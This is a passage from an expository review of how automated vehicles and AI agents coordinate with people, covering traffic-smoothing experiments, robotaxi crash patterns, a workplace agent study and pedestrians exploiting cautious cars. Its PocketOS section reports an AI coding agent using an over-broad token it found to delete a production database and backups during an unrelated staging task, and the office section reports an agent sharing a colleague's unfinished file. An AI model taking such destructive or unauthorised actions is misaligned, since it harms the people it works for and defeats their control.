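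In Experiment B, a person drove the controlled car using much the same strategy as FollowerStopper. The table compares the period when each wave was uncontrolled with the best period of control. Variation in speed is the standard deviation across all the cars, and throughput is the number of cars passing a point per hour.

| Experiment | What set the controlled car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
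|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FollowerStopper, with U from an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained driver, with U from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Proportional-integral controller alone | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

In Experiment A, average fuel use across all cars on the ring fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 kilometres. Hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre.

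Stern and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and choosing the best period overstates the effect. Later in Experiment A, when they returned to 7.5 metres per second, throughput was only 6 per cent higher than in the wave, and fuel use was 32 per cent lower. The highest throughput of that run, 2,133 cars an hour, came after they had switched the controller off, perhaps because the smooth flow took a while to break up. In Experiment C, the ring carried 2,160 cars an hour before the wave appeared and 1,711 under control. The controller removed the first wave, but a second one formed and also had to be damped. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one car can make traffic smoother and cut its fuel use, but much weaker evidence that it lets a road carry more cars.

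### Whether the rule or the machine did the work

The driver in Experiment B was Matt Bunting, one of the researchers. He first followed the same instructions as everyone else. After a wave had formed, he was told to "drive with an average speed of 14 miles per hour", slowing only for safety. An observer calculated that figure from the average speed of the previous lap and later raised it to 16. Bunting controlled his speed without automation throughout.

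At 16 miles an hour, hard braking across the ring fell from 9.50 events per car per kilometre to 2.27. When Bunting went back to closing gaps like the other drivers, the rate rose to 9.43. Only the rule had changed, not the driver or the car, which is the best reason to think that the rule also caused most of the effect in Experiment A.

FollowerStopper does seem to have steadied traffic more than a human driver could alone. At a target of 7 metres a second, it held the variation in speed to 0.67 metres a second, whereas Bunting, aiming for 7.15, held it to 1.19. Some of that difference may be luck, since these were single runs. FollowerStopper could also react to the gap many times a second, while a person has to judge it by eye. Bunting's throughput was slightly higher, though, at 2,008 cars an hour against 1,915. Bunting also did about as well as the fully automatic controller in Experiment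 C, though only Bunting had an observer's help.

Experiment B does not show that ordinary drivers would do the same, because Bunting had practised extensively and knew the purpose of the test. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) tested drivers on a closed circuit before and after a course in smoother following, with more encouraging results. After the course they left larger and more variable gaps, and their estimated fuel use fell, with no significant change in average speed. Practice on the circuit could explain some of this, and a test soon after the course cannot show whether the habit lasts.

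Stern and colleagues also cite an earlier track test with five cars, in which the leader slowed down as if passing through a jam. The third car had left a large gap beforehand, so it kept its cruising speed without needing an estimate of the average speed.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Researchers tested the idea on an open motorway in Nashville in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-layer control system they used. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic conditions and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller in each car combined that target with the car's sensor readings and overrode the factory-fitted cruise control.

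The planner used traffic speeds from the data company INRIX and from the test cars. INRIX supplied speeds once a minute, averaged across all lanes over stretches of about half a mile, but these were about three minutes old. A car at 10 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. The test cars supplemented the INRIX data by reporting their own speeds every second.

The fleet had Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota models. The researchers could command the Toyotas' acceleration directly, but in the others they could only change the cruise-control settings. They ran the test on five mornings, and Piccoli reports that they trained more than 150 drivers for it. Because the parts were interchangeable, they could choose the next run's controller using data less than 24 hours old. That was sensible engineering, but it means they tested a changing set of rules over the week.

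Published results for the whole fleet are sparse given the scale of the test. Three months afterwards, Piccoli called the preliminary effect significant but gave no figure. The abstract of the journal version, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes the system but gives no result for fuel or flow. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) covers the controllers that the team trained by trial and error in simulation. Its abstract mentions smoothing benefits on the road, also without a number.

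The most specific figure, an energy saving of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, comes from *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley part of the team. If a third of the traffic were close enough to benefit, the saving over the whole road would be 5 to 7 per cent. The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data from Chassis* (Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues, 2025). Its energy results, according to the same paper, rely heavily on models that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and slope, whereas every car on the ring had a fuel logger.

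*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a result for one Toyota on one morning, separate from the fleet's result. The paper tracks the car along lane 3 of the four-lane road, using trajectories from 276 roadside cameras. The paper's controller calculated three accelerations: one that would keep the car safe if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible, one that would bring the car to the target speed, and one that anticipated what the vehicle ahead would do next. It then used the lowest of the three.

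Hayat and colleagues compared the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota with those up to 400 metres behind it as they passed through a single wave. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² ahead and 9.4 m²/s² behind, a reduction of 52 per cent. Stern and colleagues reported their ring results as standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. By that measure, the reduction was about 31 per cent on the motorway, compared with 81 per cent in Experiment A.

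The effect also faded with distance. Variance was 52 per cent lower over the first 600 metres behind the Toyota than ahead of it, 22 per cent lower over the first 1,000 metres, and 5 per cent higher over 1,400 metres. The paper's introduction gives a 50 per cent reduction over 1,400 metres, which its table contradicts. Lane 1, which had no automated car, had stop-and-go traffic throughout the same stretch. That makes it less likely that the wave was dying out by itself, though one wave is a small sample.

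People did some of the work in Nashville too. The Toyota's controller could only start above 20 miles an hour, and another vehicle cutting in close could switch it off. If traffic looked likely to stay below that speed, a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the controller's commands on a computer and the driver followed them by hand.

### Why success on a ring need not carry over

On a ring, a wave that gets past the controlled car comes round again, so the car has another chance to weaken it. The car ahead is also the last in the line of cars following the controlled car, so the controlled car gradually smooths the traffic in front of it. On a motorway, the controlled car meets each wave once, and the cars in front do not benefit from its driving.

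A single-lane ring also keeps other drivers out of the gap ahead of the controlled car. FollowerStopper and similar controllers work by letting that gap open and then using it, but on a road with several lanes another driver can move into it. The controlled car then has to slow to restore the gap, which can start the disturbance it was meant to prevent. Stern and colleagues make this point, and note that a lane change can also help, because the driver leaves a gap in the old lane. A motorway controller has to keep its gap large enough to absorb a wave but small enough not to encourage other drivers to move into it.

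The correct speed is also harder to find on a motorway. The ring has one average speed, which an observer can work out by timing a lap, but motorway traffic a kilometre ahead may be moving at quite a different speed. Hayat and colleagues describe a resulting problem. When the radar stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, a car that assumed this vehicle was still going at its last measured speed could settle into driving more slowly than the traffic, which kept the gap too long for the radar to detect the vehicle again. They made the car assume instead that the gap was growing, so that it gradually sped up.

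New waves can also form behind the controlled car, which limits how much of the road one car can steady. Congested traffic might use about 25 metres of lane per car, so an effect that reaches 600 metres covers about 24 cars. Keeping a whole lane within reach would then take roughly one controlled car in 25, or 4 per cent, close to the share on the ring. Hayat and colleagues expected a share of 1 to 3 per cent on the interstate. The 4 per cent estimate is rough because it assumes even spacing and extrapolates from one wave, but a 2020 simulation study, *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles*, is consistent with it. The study found that the average distance between connected cars mattered most. With 500 metres between them, control removed 72 to 80 per cent of the delay, depending on how much traffic information the system had.

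Theory does not give a single minimum share of automated cars either. In *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (September 2026), Bahavarnia and Taha calculated the smallest number needed to stabilise a single-lane ring on which people drive differently from one another. Many earlier studies required the combined gain, multiplied as at the start of this section, to be at most 1 for waves of every period. A short ring can be stable without meeting that test, because only certain waves fit round it. Bahavarnia and Taha instead checked directly that no disturbance grows, which cut the required share by 17 per cent in a standard case.

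In another simulation, cutting the share of automated cars by 62 per cent made the cars stray 28 per cent further from their even spacing. A measure of how much model error the system could tolerate fell by 92 per cent. A road with the minimum share of automated cars would therefore be stable in theory, but a modest change in how people drive could make it unstable.

### Cars that share data by radio

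Radar gives a car the distance and relative speed of its leader. A radio link can also carry the leader's acceleration, or even its braking command, before the speed has changed much. Cooperative adaptive cruise control uses such links between cars that follow one another in a group. To see what the extra information is worth, add a term for the leader's acceleration, u′, to the cruise-control rule from the previous section:

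acceleration = k₁(s − τv) + k₂(u − v) + k₃u′

The same steps as before then give the condition for string stability, for k₃ between 0 and 1:

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2(1 − k₃)

This is the old condition when k₃ is zero, but when k₃ is 0.5 the left side only has to reach 1. The unstable line in the earlier example had a total of 1.03, so it becomes stable if each car copies half of its leader's acceleration. At 30 metres a second its gaps stay at about 22 metres, whereas without the radio the same cars would need about 37 metres to be stable. The calculation ignores delays in the radio, engine and brakes, and any delay reduces the benefit.

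Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Rings on Highways*, distinguish this from connected cruise control, in which a single car receives data from several vehicles ahead and adjusts to all of them. The car can start slowing before the one directly ahead does, so it can slow more gently. They also propose sending data forwards, so that an automated car responds partly to a radio-equipped, human-driven car some way behind it. This recreates the advantage of the ring, where the automated car can respond to its own effect on the traffic behind.

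In the simulation, cars at the back of a line with one such pair slowed less than those at the back of a line with many automated cars that had no radios. Only two vehicles need to take part, and only one of them needs automation. But the evidence comes from a simulation with a single lane, no lane changes and human drivers who all behave identically.

Lee and colleagues describe a 1997 demonstration of cooperative cruise control on Interstate 15 in San Diego, where cars linked by radio drove in close formation at high speed. The difficulties included unreliable communication, imprecise positioning and the cost of extending the roadside equipment, and the programme ended when federal research budgets tightened. The demonstration showed that a group made up entirely of equipped cars could work, but it did not test whether such cars help when they are scattered among ordinary drivers. The Nashville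 cars did not test this either, since their target speeds came from a central server and not from the car in front.

The required share is awkward because the system helps only when one equipped car follows another. If a proportion p of cars have the system and they are mixed in at random, an equipped car has another equipped car ahead of it with probability p. At a 10 per cent share, nine in ten equipped cars are following an ordinary car and have to fall back on ordinary cruise control. At 40 per cent, six in ten still have to.

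A dedicated lane avoids this problem by bringing the equipped cars together, but it crowds the other lanes when few cars are equipped. If one lane of four is reserved and only 10 per cent of cars can use it, the remaining 90 per cent have to share three lanes, and each of those lanes carries 20 per cent more traffic than before. Lyu and colleagues' results on bunching also suggest that a lane full of automated cars that amplify waves could be worse than the mixed traffic it replaced.

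*Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites work in which connected vehicles improved traffic even when they were few and had no reserved lanes. It also describes tests of "vehicle awareness devices", transmitters that let a human-driven car serve as the leader of an equipped one. They increase the number of usable leader-follower pairs without automating any more cars. Most of this evidence comes from simulation or analysis. Road tests have usually involved only a few connected cars, too few to show the effect on a whole stream of traffic.

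### Intersections with reserved time slots

Vehicles crossing an intersection need the same piece of road, so in 2004 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed that automated cars book it in advance. A program at the junction divides the area into small tiles. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed and intended direction. The program calculates which tiles the car would occupy at each moment and checks them against existing bookings. It confirms the slot if there is no overlap and rejects the request otherwise. A car may enter only with a confirmed slot, so one whose request is rejected slows down and sends another.

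Suppose a northbound car has booked the centre of the junction from four to six seconds after noon. The program rejects a request from an eastbound car that would reach the centre at five seconds, so that car slows slightly, requests a slot starting at six and a half seconds, and crosses without stopping. Cars could not end up waiting indefinitely in the way robotaxis do at the four-way stop, because the program sets the order and no car has to predict what another will do.

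The original scheme needs every vehicle to take part, since a car without a booking could hit a car that has one. Dresner and Stone later adapted it to admit human drivers, who obey ordinary traffic lights. The program treats every path with a green light as occupied, because it cannot predict exactly when a human driver will cross. Automated cars facing a red light can still book a slot if their route avoids those paths. If people obey the lights, this is safe whatever the share of automated cars, but the gain is small while most drivers are human, because the paths with green lights take up most of the junction.

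Stone's group later designed a version for human-driven cars with a radio and some form of cruise control. The driver accepts a slot, and the car holds the speed needed to meet it. The car crosses more predictably than it would with an unaided driver, so the program can reserve less space around it. The evidence for these designs comes mainly from simulation.

The same is true of a related approach in which vehicles work out their own timing. In *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres (2019) applied it across a road network and found "radically improved roadway capacity" compared with all-human traffic. This comparison shows the value of coordinating connected vehicles, but not how much of that value remains when some of the cars at the junction cannot be coordinated.

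## Mismatched expectations between people and automated agents

When expectations are mismatched, people and automated agents each act on a wrong prediction of the other, although both may be acting reasonably by their own standards. This differs from a slowdown that grows along a line of cars, which can happen even if every driver knows exactly how the others will react.

Suppose a robotaxi waiting to turn left moves forward on a green light, then stops because an oncoming car is closer than its software allows. The driver behind expects it to complete the turn, looks up the road for the next gap and runs into it. Following a car that has started to turn usually works when a human is driving it. The robotaxi stopped out of caution, but its plan depended on the driver behind stopping too.

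One test for a mismatch is whether the failure would have been avoided if both sides had predicted each other correctly and nothing else had changed. A driver reading a text message will hit a stopped car however predictable the car is, so that crash is an error rather than a mismatch. Drivers who deliberately cut in front of a cautious self-driving car have usually predicted its behaviour very well, but their goals conflict with its passenger's.

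From the outside, a collision caused by mismatched expectations can look the same as one caused by inattention. A February 2026 crash report from NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, concerns a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the right-hand lane at a red light in San Francisco. A car that had stopped behind it moved forward and hit it. The driver may just have been inattentive. But California generally allows a right turn on red after a stop, so the driver may have expected the robotaxi to turn and looked left for traffic. In that case, the crash would involve both a mismatch and some carelessness.

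Mismatched expectations can be hard to separate from conflicting goals. Suppose a driver speeds up to stay ahead where two lanes merge, and an automated car hits them because its software predicted that they would make room. The crash is a result of mismatched expectations, since a correct prediction would have prevented it. Better signals might also prevent it, but the driver and the car would still have conflicting goals because both are trying to go first.

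### Human drivers who hit automated cars from behind

Crash records are one place to look for mismatched expectations on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crashes involving driverless and human-driven vehicles, cites a 2017 analysis of California's earliest crash reports from automated vehicle tests. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, usually while the automated vehicle was stopped or nearly stopped.

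The pattern has persisted. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract details from 970 Californian crash reports dated between October 2014 and March 2026. Of these, 266 (27.4 per cent) described a rear-end collision involving a stopped automated vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026.

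One type of crash can make up a high share of a fleet's crashes without happening at a high rate. *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. In the study, Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent lower, its rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91 per cent lower, and its rate of being hit from behind by another vehicle was 40 per cent lower.

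These figures explain most of the apparent pattern. If Waymo's overall crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, and its rate of being hit from behind is 0.60 times the human rate, then crashes of this type make up a share of Waymo's total that is 0.60/0.32, or about 1.9, times the share for human drivers. If they were 20 per cent of human drivers' crashes, they would be about 38 per cent of Waymo's, even though Waymos are hit from behind less often. When a car causes fewer crashes, those caused by other people make up a larger share of its total. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study had only 64 police-reportable Waymo incidents, according to the trade publication Collision Repair Mag, and splitting them by type leaves few in each group.

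A mismatch is more plausible when the robotaxi behaves differently from a human driver. Of the 48 crashes that Understanding AI counted, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where most human drivers would have stopped too. Six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, four after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger, and 13 while it was moving. These last three groups total 23 crashes, and probably far fewer than that involved a mismatch. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people hit human drivers who are yielding or dropping off passengers.

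### Reading a vehicle's intentions

Residents' complaints are more direct evidence that people cannot always tell what a robotaxi will do. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that people in San Francisco sent to the state regulator about paid robotaxi services. One commenter wrote that drivers found it "challenging to anticipate how these robot cars will respond". Others described cars that stopped for no visible reason, or signalled one way and went the other. Many missed the eye contact and hand gestures they would exchange with a driver, especially when crossing on foot.

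Of 2,283 sentences, Nordhoff counted 76 about missing communication and 26 about unpredictability. These counts are rough because a sentence counted if it contained two keywords from a list, and the list for communication included general words such as "unsafe" and "cyclist". People with a complaint are also more likely to write to a regulator, and the comments end in August 2023, several generations of software ago. The comments are good evidence of what kinds of confusion occur, but not of how common those kinds are now.

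Many researchers now design controllers for automated cars that predict how a human driver will respond to the car's next move, but controlled tests with real drivers are scarce. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) found that researchers often evaluate these controllers only against simulated drivers. The developers of one of the most influential controllers tested it on eight people. Studies that examine real drivers closely tend to use pre-programmed cars that cannot react to them.

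Scarì and colleagues tested that controller in a driving simulator, where people merged onto a motorway alongside either the controller or another person. They measured whether the merge succeeded, how safe the drivers felt, how hard they had to work and how predictable they found the other car. They found that the last three measures can reveal differences in drivers' experience that the usual performance figures miss. A controller can therefore merge without a collision even when the driver in the next lane cannot predict what it will do.

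### Reciprocity when the car steers itself

Drivers also rely on conventions, such as taking turns to give way on a narrow road, and automation can disturb these even when a person is at the controls. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied this with a version of the game of chicken. They paired 300 people recruited online. Each person steered a small robot car over the internet, seeing the road through its camera, and the two cars drove towards each other on a single-lane road. Leaving the road to let the other pass cut a car's speed by 75 per cent. Each pair played ten rounds, and each player could earn a bonus of up to $1.50 a round, which shrank with every second they took.

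If b is the benefit of driving straight through and c the smaller cost of swerving, each player's payoffs are:

| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 (crash) | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

With b at 10 and c at 4, two players who always swerve get 6 each. If they take turns swerving, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. But one of them has to swerve first, with no guarantee that the other will swerve in the next round.

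Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle and left the player to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment if the player had not. When both players go straight, automatic steering changes each player's payoff from 0 to b − c\*, where c\* is the amount deducted for the automatic swerve. If c\* is 3, going straight earns 7 or 10, depending on the other player, while swerving still earns 6. Neither player then has a reason to swerve in a single round, although taking turns would still earn each of them an average of 8 per round.

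Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table gives the percentage of rounds in which players gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Turn-taking was rare without messages, even between people driving without assistance. Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking and also made the messages nearly useless. Players drove faster and almost never swerved before the warning sounded, so the other player had no early sign to respond to. They sent and received a message in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, often because the cars had already passed each other.

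This part of the experiment demonstrates how people lose the signals they use to predict one another. It does not demonstrate a wrong prediction about the machine, because both players knew what assistance the other had. A supplementary test comes closer to showing mismatched expectations. Fifteen pairs played five rounds with automatic steering and then five without, and the researchers told them when it was switched off. A head-on crash was possible again, but the players did not give way significantly more often. They seem to have kept habits that suited the earlier rounds, though with only fifteen pairs, a moderate increase in giving way could easily have gone undetected.

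The loss of reciprocity did not cost the players money. Among pairs with messages, those with automatic steering earned about $0.65 a round, compared with $0.56 for those without assistance. They also earned more than the pairs who had managed to take turns. In the numerical example, this would be like a c\* of 1, which gives both players 9 for going straight and makes taking turns pointless. The pairs with both kinds of assistance are more worrying because they rarely took turns, even though doing so would have earned them the most, since their cars stopped and then slowed down before swerving.

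*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with 240 people, using either robot cars or virtual ones. Again, no pair with automatic steering took turns. Players gave way before the warning distance 37.9 per cent of the time without automatic steering and 6.6 per cent of the time with it. The result seems robust for this game. Real drivers rarely meet the same stranger ten times in a row, so the finding may apply best to places where people meet repeatedly, such as a narrow residential street or an office.

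### Displays that announce what a vehicle will do

If people miss eye contact and gestures, an obvious remedy is a display on the outside of the car, which engineers call an external human-machine interface. It might be a strip of lights, a symbol or a written message telling a pedestrian that the car is about to stop. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2024) cites trials of driverless shuttles in Europe in which pedestrians asked for such information.

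Displays on automated vehicles seem to help pedestrians when they are correct. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, De Clercq and colleagues (2019) had 28 people watch approaching cars in virtual reality and hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. People felt safer in front of a yielding car if it had a display. They understood a written message immediately but had to learn what the other displays meant.

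An automated vehicle's display can mislead pedestrians when it is wrong. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Holländer and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment with 18 people, some of whom saw displays that gave false information. Their trust and willingness to cross dropped sharply after a false message but recovered very quickly. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested 60 people in a walk-in simulator. After many crossings in which the display had been right, some people stepped out in front of a car that had its display on but did not yield. They had come to rely too much on the display and too little on the car's movement.

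Nobody could get hurt in these experiments, so they may exaggerate how readily people would step out in front of a real car. But the mechanism is plausible. People have little reason to keep checking a car's speed when its display is nearly always right, and checking would protect them when the display is wrong.

Many of the field studies that Wang and colleagues review found that drivers and pedestrians communicate mainly by how they move, and less by gestures. Wang and colleagues also recorded a small electric vehicle driving through shared spaces in Sydney and counted 304 reactions from pedestrians. People changed their path in 108 cases, moved aside in 40, stopped to give way in 22, and gestured for the vehicle to go first in only two. The driver avoided communicating directly, which probably made gestures rarer, but it still seems wise to get the braking right before adding a display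 to the front of a car. Slowing early and smoothly gives the pedestrian most of the information a display would, and it also informs the driver behind, who cannot see the display.

### Team Agent and the unwritten rules of an office

Office conventions are even less visible than those of the road. The study by Qadri and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the most detailed account so far of what happens when an agent does not know them. The agent, Team Agent, had its own account, like an employee. People could call on it by name, but it also acted unprompted, for example by filing bugs, scheduling meetings or suggesting that an argument move elsewhere. Over the five months, the agent wrote over 11,000 of the more than 41,000 turns in its conversations with the teams.

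The interviews took place in June and July 2026 and lasted about 45 minutes each. The 17 participants came from 11 teams. Eleven of them were software engineers, and the others were researchers and managers. Some had used the agent for a week and others for the full five months. Participants were chosen to include both people who had a good opinion of the agent and people who had a bad one.

One recurring problem was that Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative. It quoted old or speculative notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. The team hadn't labelled the plans it had dropped because colleagues usually know which ones they are, and it assumed that anyone working with them would know too. The false error reports that developers spent part of a morning on had a similar cause.

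In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice-president belonged to the team, but people there understood that executives do not handle individual bugs. Tagging the wrong person that many times adds noise for everyone who follows those bugs.

In the third case, a participant had saved an unfinished poster in the team's folder, relying on colleagues not to go looking for it. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant replied that it looked good and that they could not wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. This was helpful by a simple standard, because the file was relevant, the team had access to it and somebody had just asked about it. But the team's access was recorded, while whether the file could be shared was not recorded anywhere.

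Rules about what information an agent should share are hard to write down. To protect privacy, the developers kept one-to-one conversations with the agent out of its group chats. Some users then found the agent less useful because, unlike a good project manager, it could not act on what they had told it in private. One participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes could not tell what to share widely.

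People also misread the agent. One participant described a "bystander effect" in the team chat. When somebody asked for help and Team Agent reacted, colleagues assumed the problem was in hand and did not reply, although the agent was not helping. A person who reacts to a request in a chat is often dealing with it. The agent reacted without taking on the request, which left the person who had asked worse off than if it had not reacted at all. Elsewhere, the agent mistook lively discussions between two colleagues for disagreements and proposed meetings that neither wanted and that they had to turn down.

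The same initiative sometimes worked well. Team Agent found a design document that a technical lead needed. Its author had sent it a month earlier, but it had got lost in the chat. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. Making the agent passive would have lost these benefits.

Some teams treated Team Agent like a new employee, giving it small tasks within the team until it had earned more freedom. This was sensible, but it worked less well than it does with a person because the agent's abilities were so uneven. A person who is excellent at debugging has usually also learned whom not to bother with a bug. Team Agent could debug well and still bother the wrong people, so its success at one task was weak evidence of how it would do at the next. Its friendly, colleague-like manner may have made this harder to notice.

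The agent's developers are among the paper's authors. A separate group of researchers at the same company, who joined after the deployment, did all the recruitment, interviews and analysis. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations, and commented on the technical description once the paper was written. The paper reports failures openly and does not read like a defence of the product. However, several of the failures it attributes to a clash with office culture were arguably also defects, and the cultural explanation reflects better on the developers.

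The evidence is also limited because it consists of what 17 people at one technology company remembered, and the researchers did not use the chat logs to check how often each problem occurred. Nor did they compare agents with human newcomers, who also quote outdated documents and tag the wrong people. The difference may be that a colleague quietly corrects a newcomer after a few such mistakes, whereas an agent can make them in sixteen bugs before anyone says anything.

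### An automated replacement for a human teammate

In an experiment described in *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) had teams of people play a cooperative video game and replaced a human player in some teams with an automated one. The teams with an automated player performed worse and had more coordination failures than the all-human teams.

This would be expected if people had learned to anticipate a human partner and then had to play with something that moved differently. The rise in coordination failures points towards mismatched expectations more strongly than the lower score does, since people might also score lower because they try less hard beside a machine. However, players in a video game share one simple goal and can see everything their partner does, so a mismatch should be easier to repair there than in an office, where people work through documents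 and chat threads.

### The PocketOS database deletion

Access rules also rely on predictions about the people who will use them. On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it used a broadly scoped access token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

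An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had also deleted the volume's backups. The OECD's machine-written summary mentions significant data loss, but Railway recovered the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

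The best explanation of how one command could do so much damage comes from Railway, which had an interest in blaming the agent, so its account is most credible where it admits its own faults. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent found the token in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's set-up process had made it easy to create one with more access than the job required. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

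That difference makes sense only if whoever sends the command has already thought about it. Automated scripts had long used the same interface, but a person had written each script and chosen its commands in advance, whereas the agent chose the command itself while trying to fix something else. The rules did not distinguish between scripts and the agent, because the token showed only that the sender had permission.

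Mismatched expectations explain only part of the incident, because deleting a live database to fix an unrelated problem is an error by any standard. The mismatch was in the access rules, which relied on a restraint that people usually have and this agent lacked. If PocketOS and Railway had predicted the agent's behaviour correctly, they could have given it a narrower token or delayed the deletion, and the same error would have done little harm. Abdelwahab adds that agents often fail to grasp the difference between production and staging. That may be true, but it is a general remark from an interested party, not a finding about this incident.

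The problem affects more than one host. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it delays deletion of the backups. Like a longer gap between cars, the delay can help even when nobody predicts the agent's behaviour correctly, but somebody has to notice the deletion within two days.

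## How people take advantage of cautious agents

Exploiting an automated agent, unlike misreading it, requires correctly predicting what it will do. For example, a driver who would wait for a human driver exploits a robotaxi by cutting in front of it because it is sure to brake. A driver who cuts in without seeing the robotaxi is not exploiting it. The loss falls on whoever the agent is working for, such as a passenger who arrives late or a company whose agent sells something below cost.

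People are not taking advantage of a cautious agent when they take only what they are already entitled to. For example, a pedestrian with the right of way may stop waiting for automated cars once the cars reliably stop. The pedestrian gains from the cars' caution, but the passengers had no right to go first. Some of what people call bullying of automated vehicles is probably people using a right they already had.

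### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of chicken. On most streets the pedestrian gives way, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. An automated car is never drunk or distracted and it obeys the law, so anyone can step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

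The payoffs below come from a laboratory game of chicken in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). The experiment had other purposes, but its payoffs fit a road crossing well enough to show the logic. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car passenger's.

| | The car yields | The car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian waits | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
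| The pedestrian goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 (crash) |

Let q be the probability that the car yields. The pedestrian gets 100q on average by going and 70q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 50q, by waiting, so going is better whenever q is above 0.4. If the car always yields, the pedestrian does best by always going first. Once the pedestrian is in the road, yielding is still the car's best choice, because it leaves the passenger with 20 and a crash leaves the passenger with nothing. The passenger therefore gets 20 at every crossing.

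A real crash is much worse than a payoff of zero. If the pedestrian loses 10,000 points in a crash, going is better than waiting only when q, the probability that the vehicle stops, is above about 0.997. The pedestrian then does better to wait for a driver who is 99 per cent likely to stop, but to walk out in front of a machine that stops every time.

Millard-Ball says this works only if people can tell which cars are automated (The Drive, *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*). Suppose human drivers yield 90 per cent of the time and automated cars always yield. If a crash is as bad as assumed above, a pedestrian who could not tell them apart should keep waiting unless at least about 97 per cent of cars were automated. But robotaxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors and company markings, so people could take advantage of the first one on the street.

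Millard-Ball expects that automated cars will be slow in dense city centres as a result, and that some travellers will walk or cycle instead. He adds that automated cars might cut in front of one another, since each can count on the other to brake. Planners could respond by fencing pedestrians off from the road or by giving them more road space. Behaviour that passengers experience as exploitation might therefore improve the neighbourhood.

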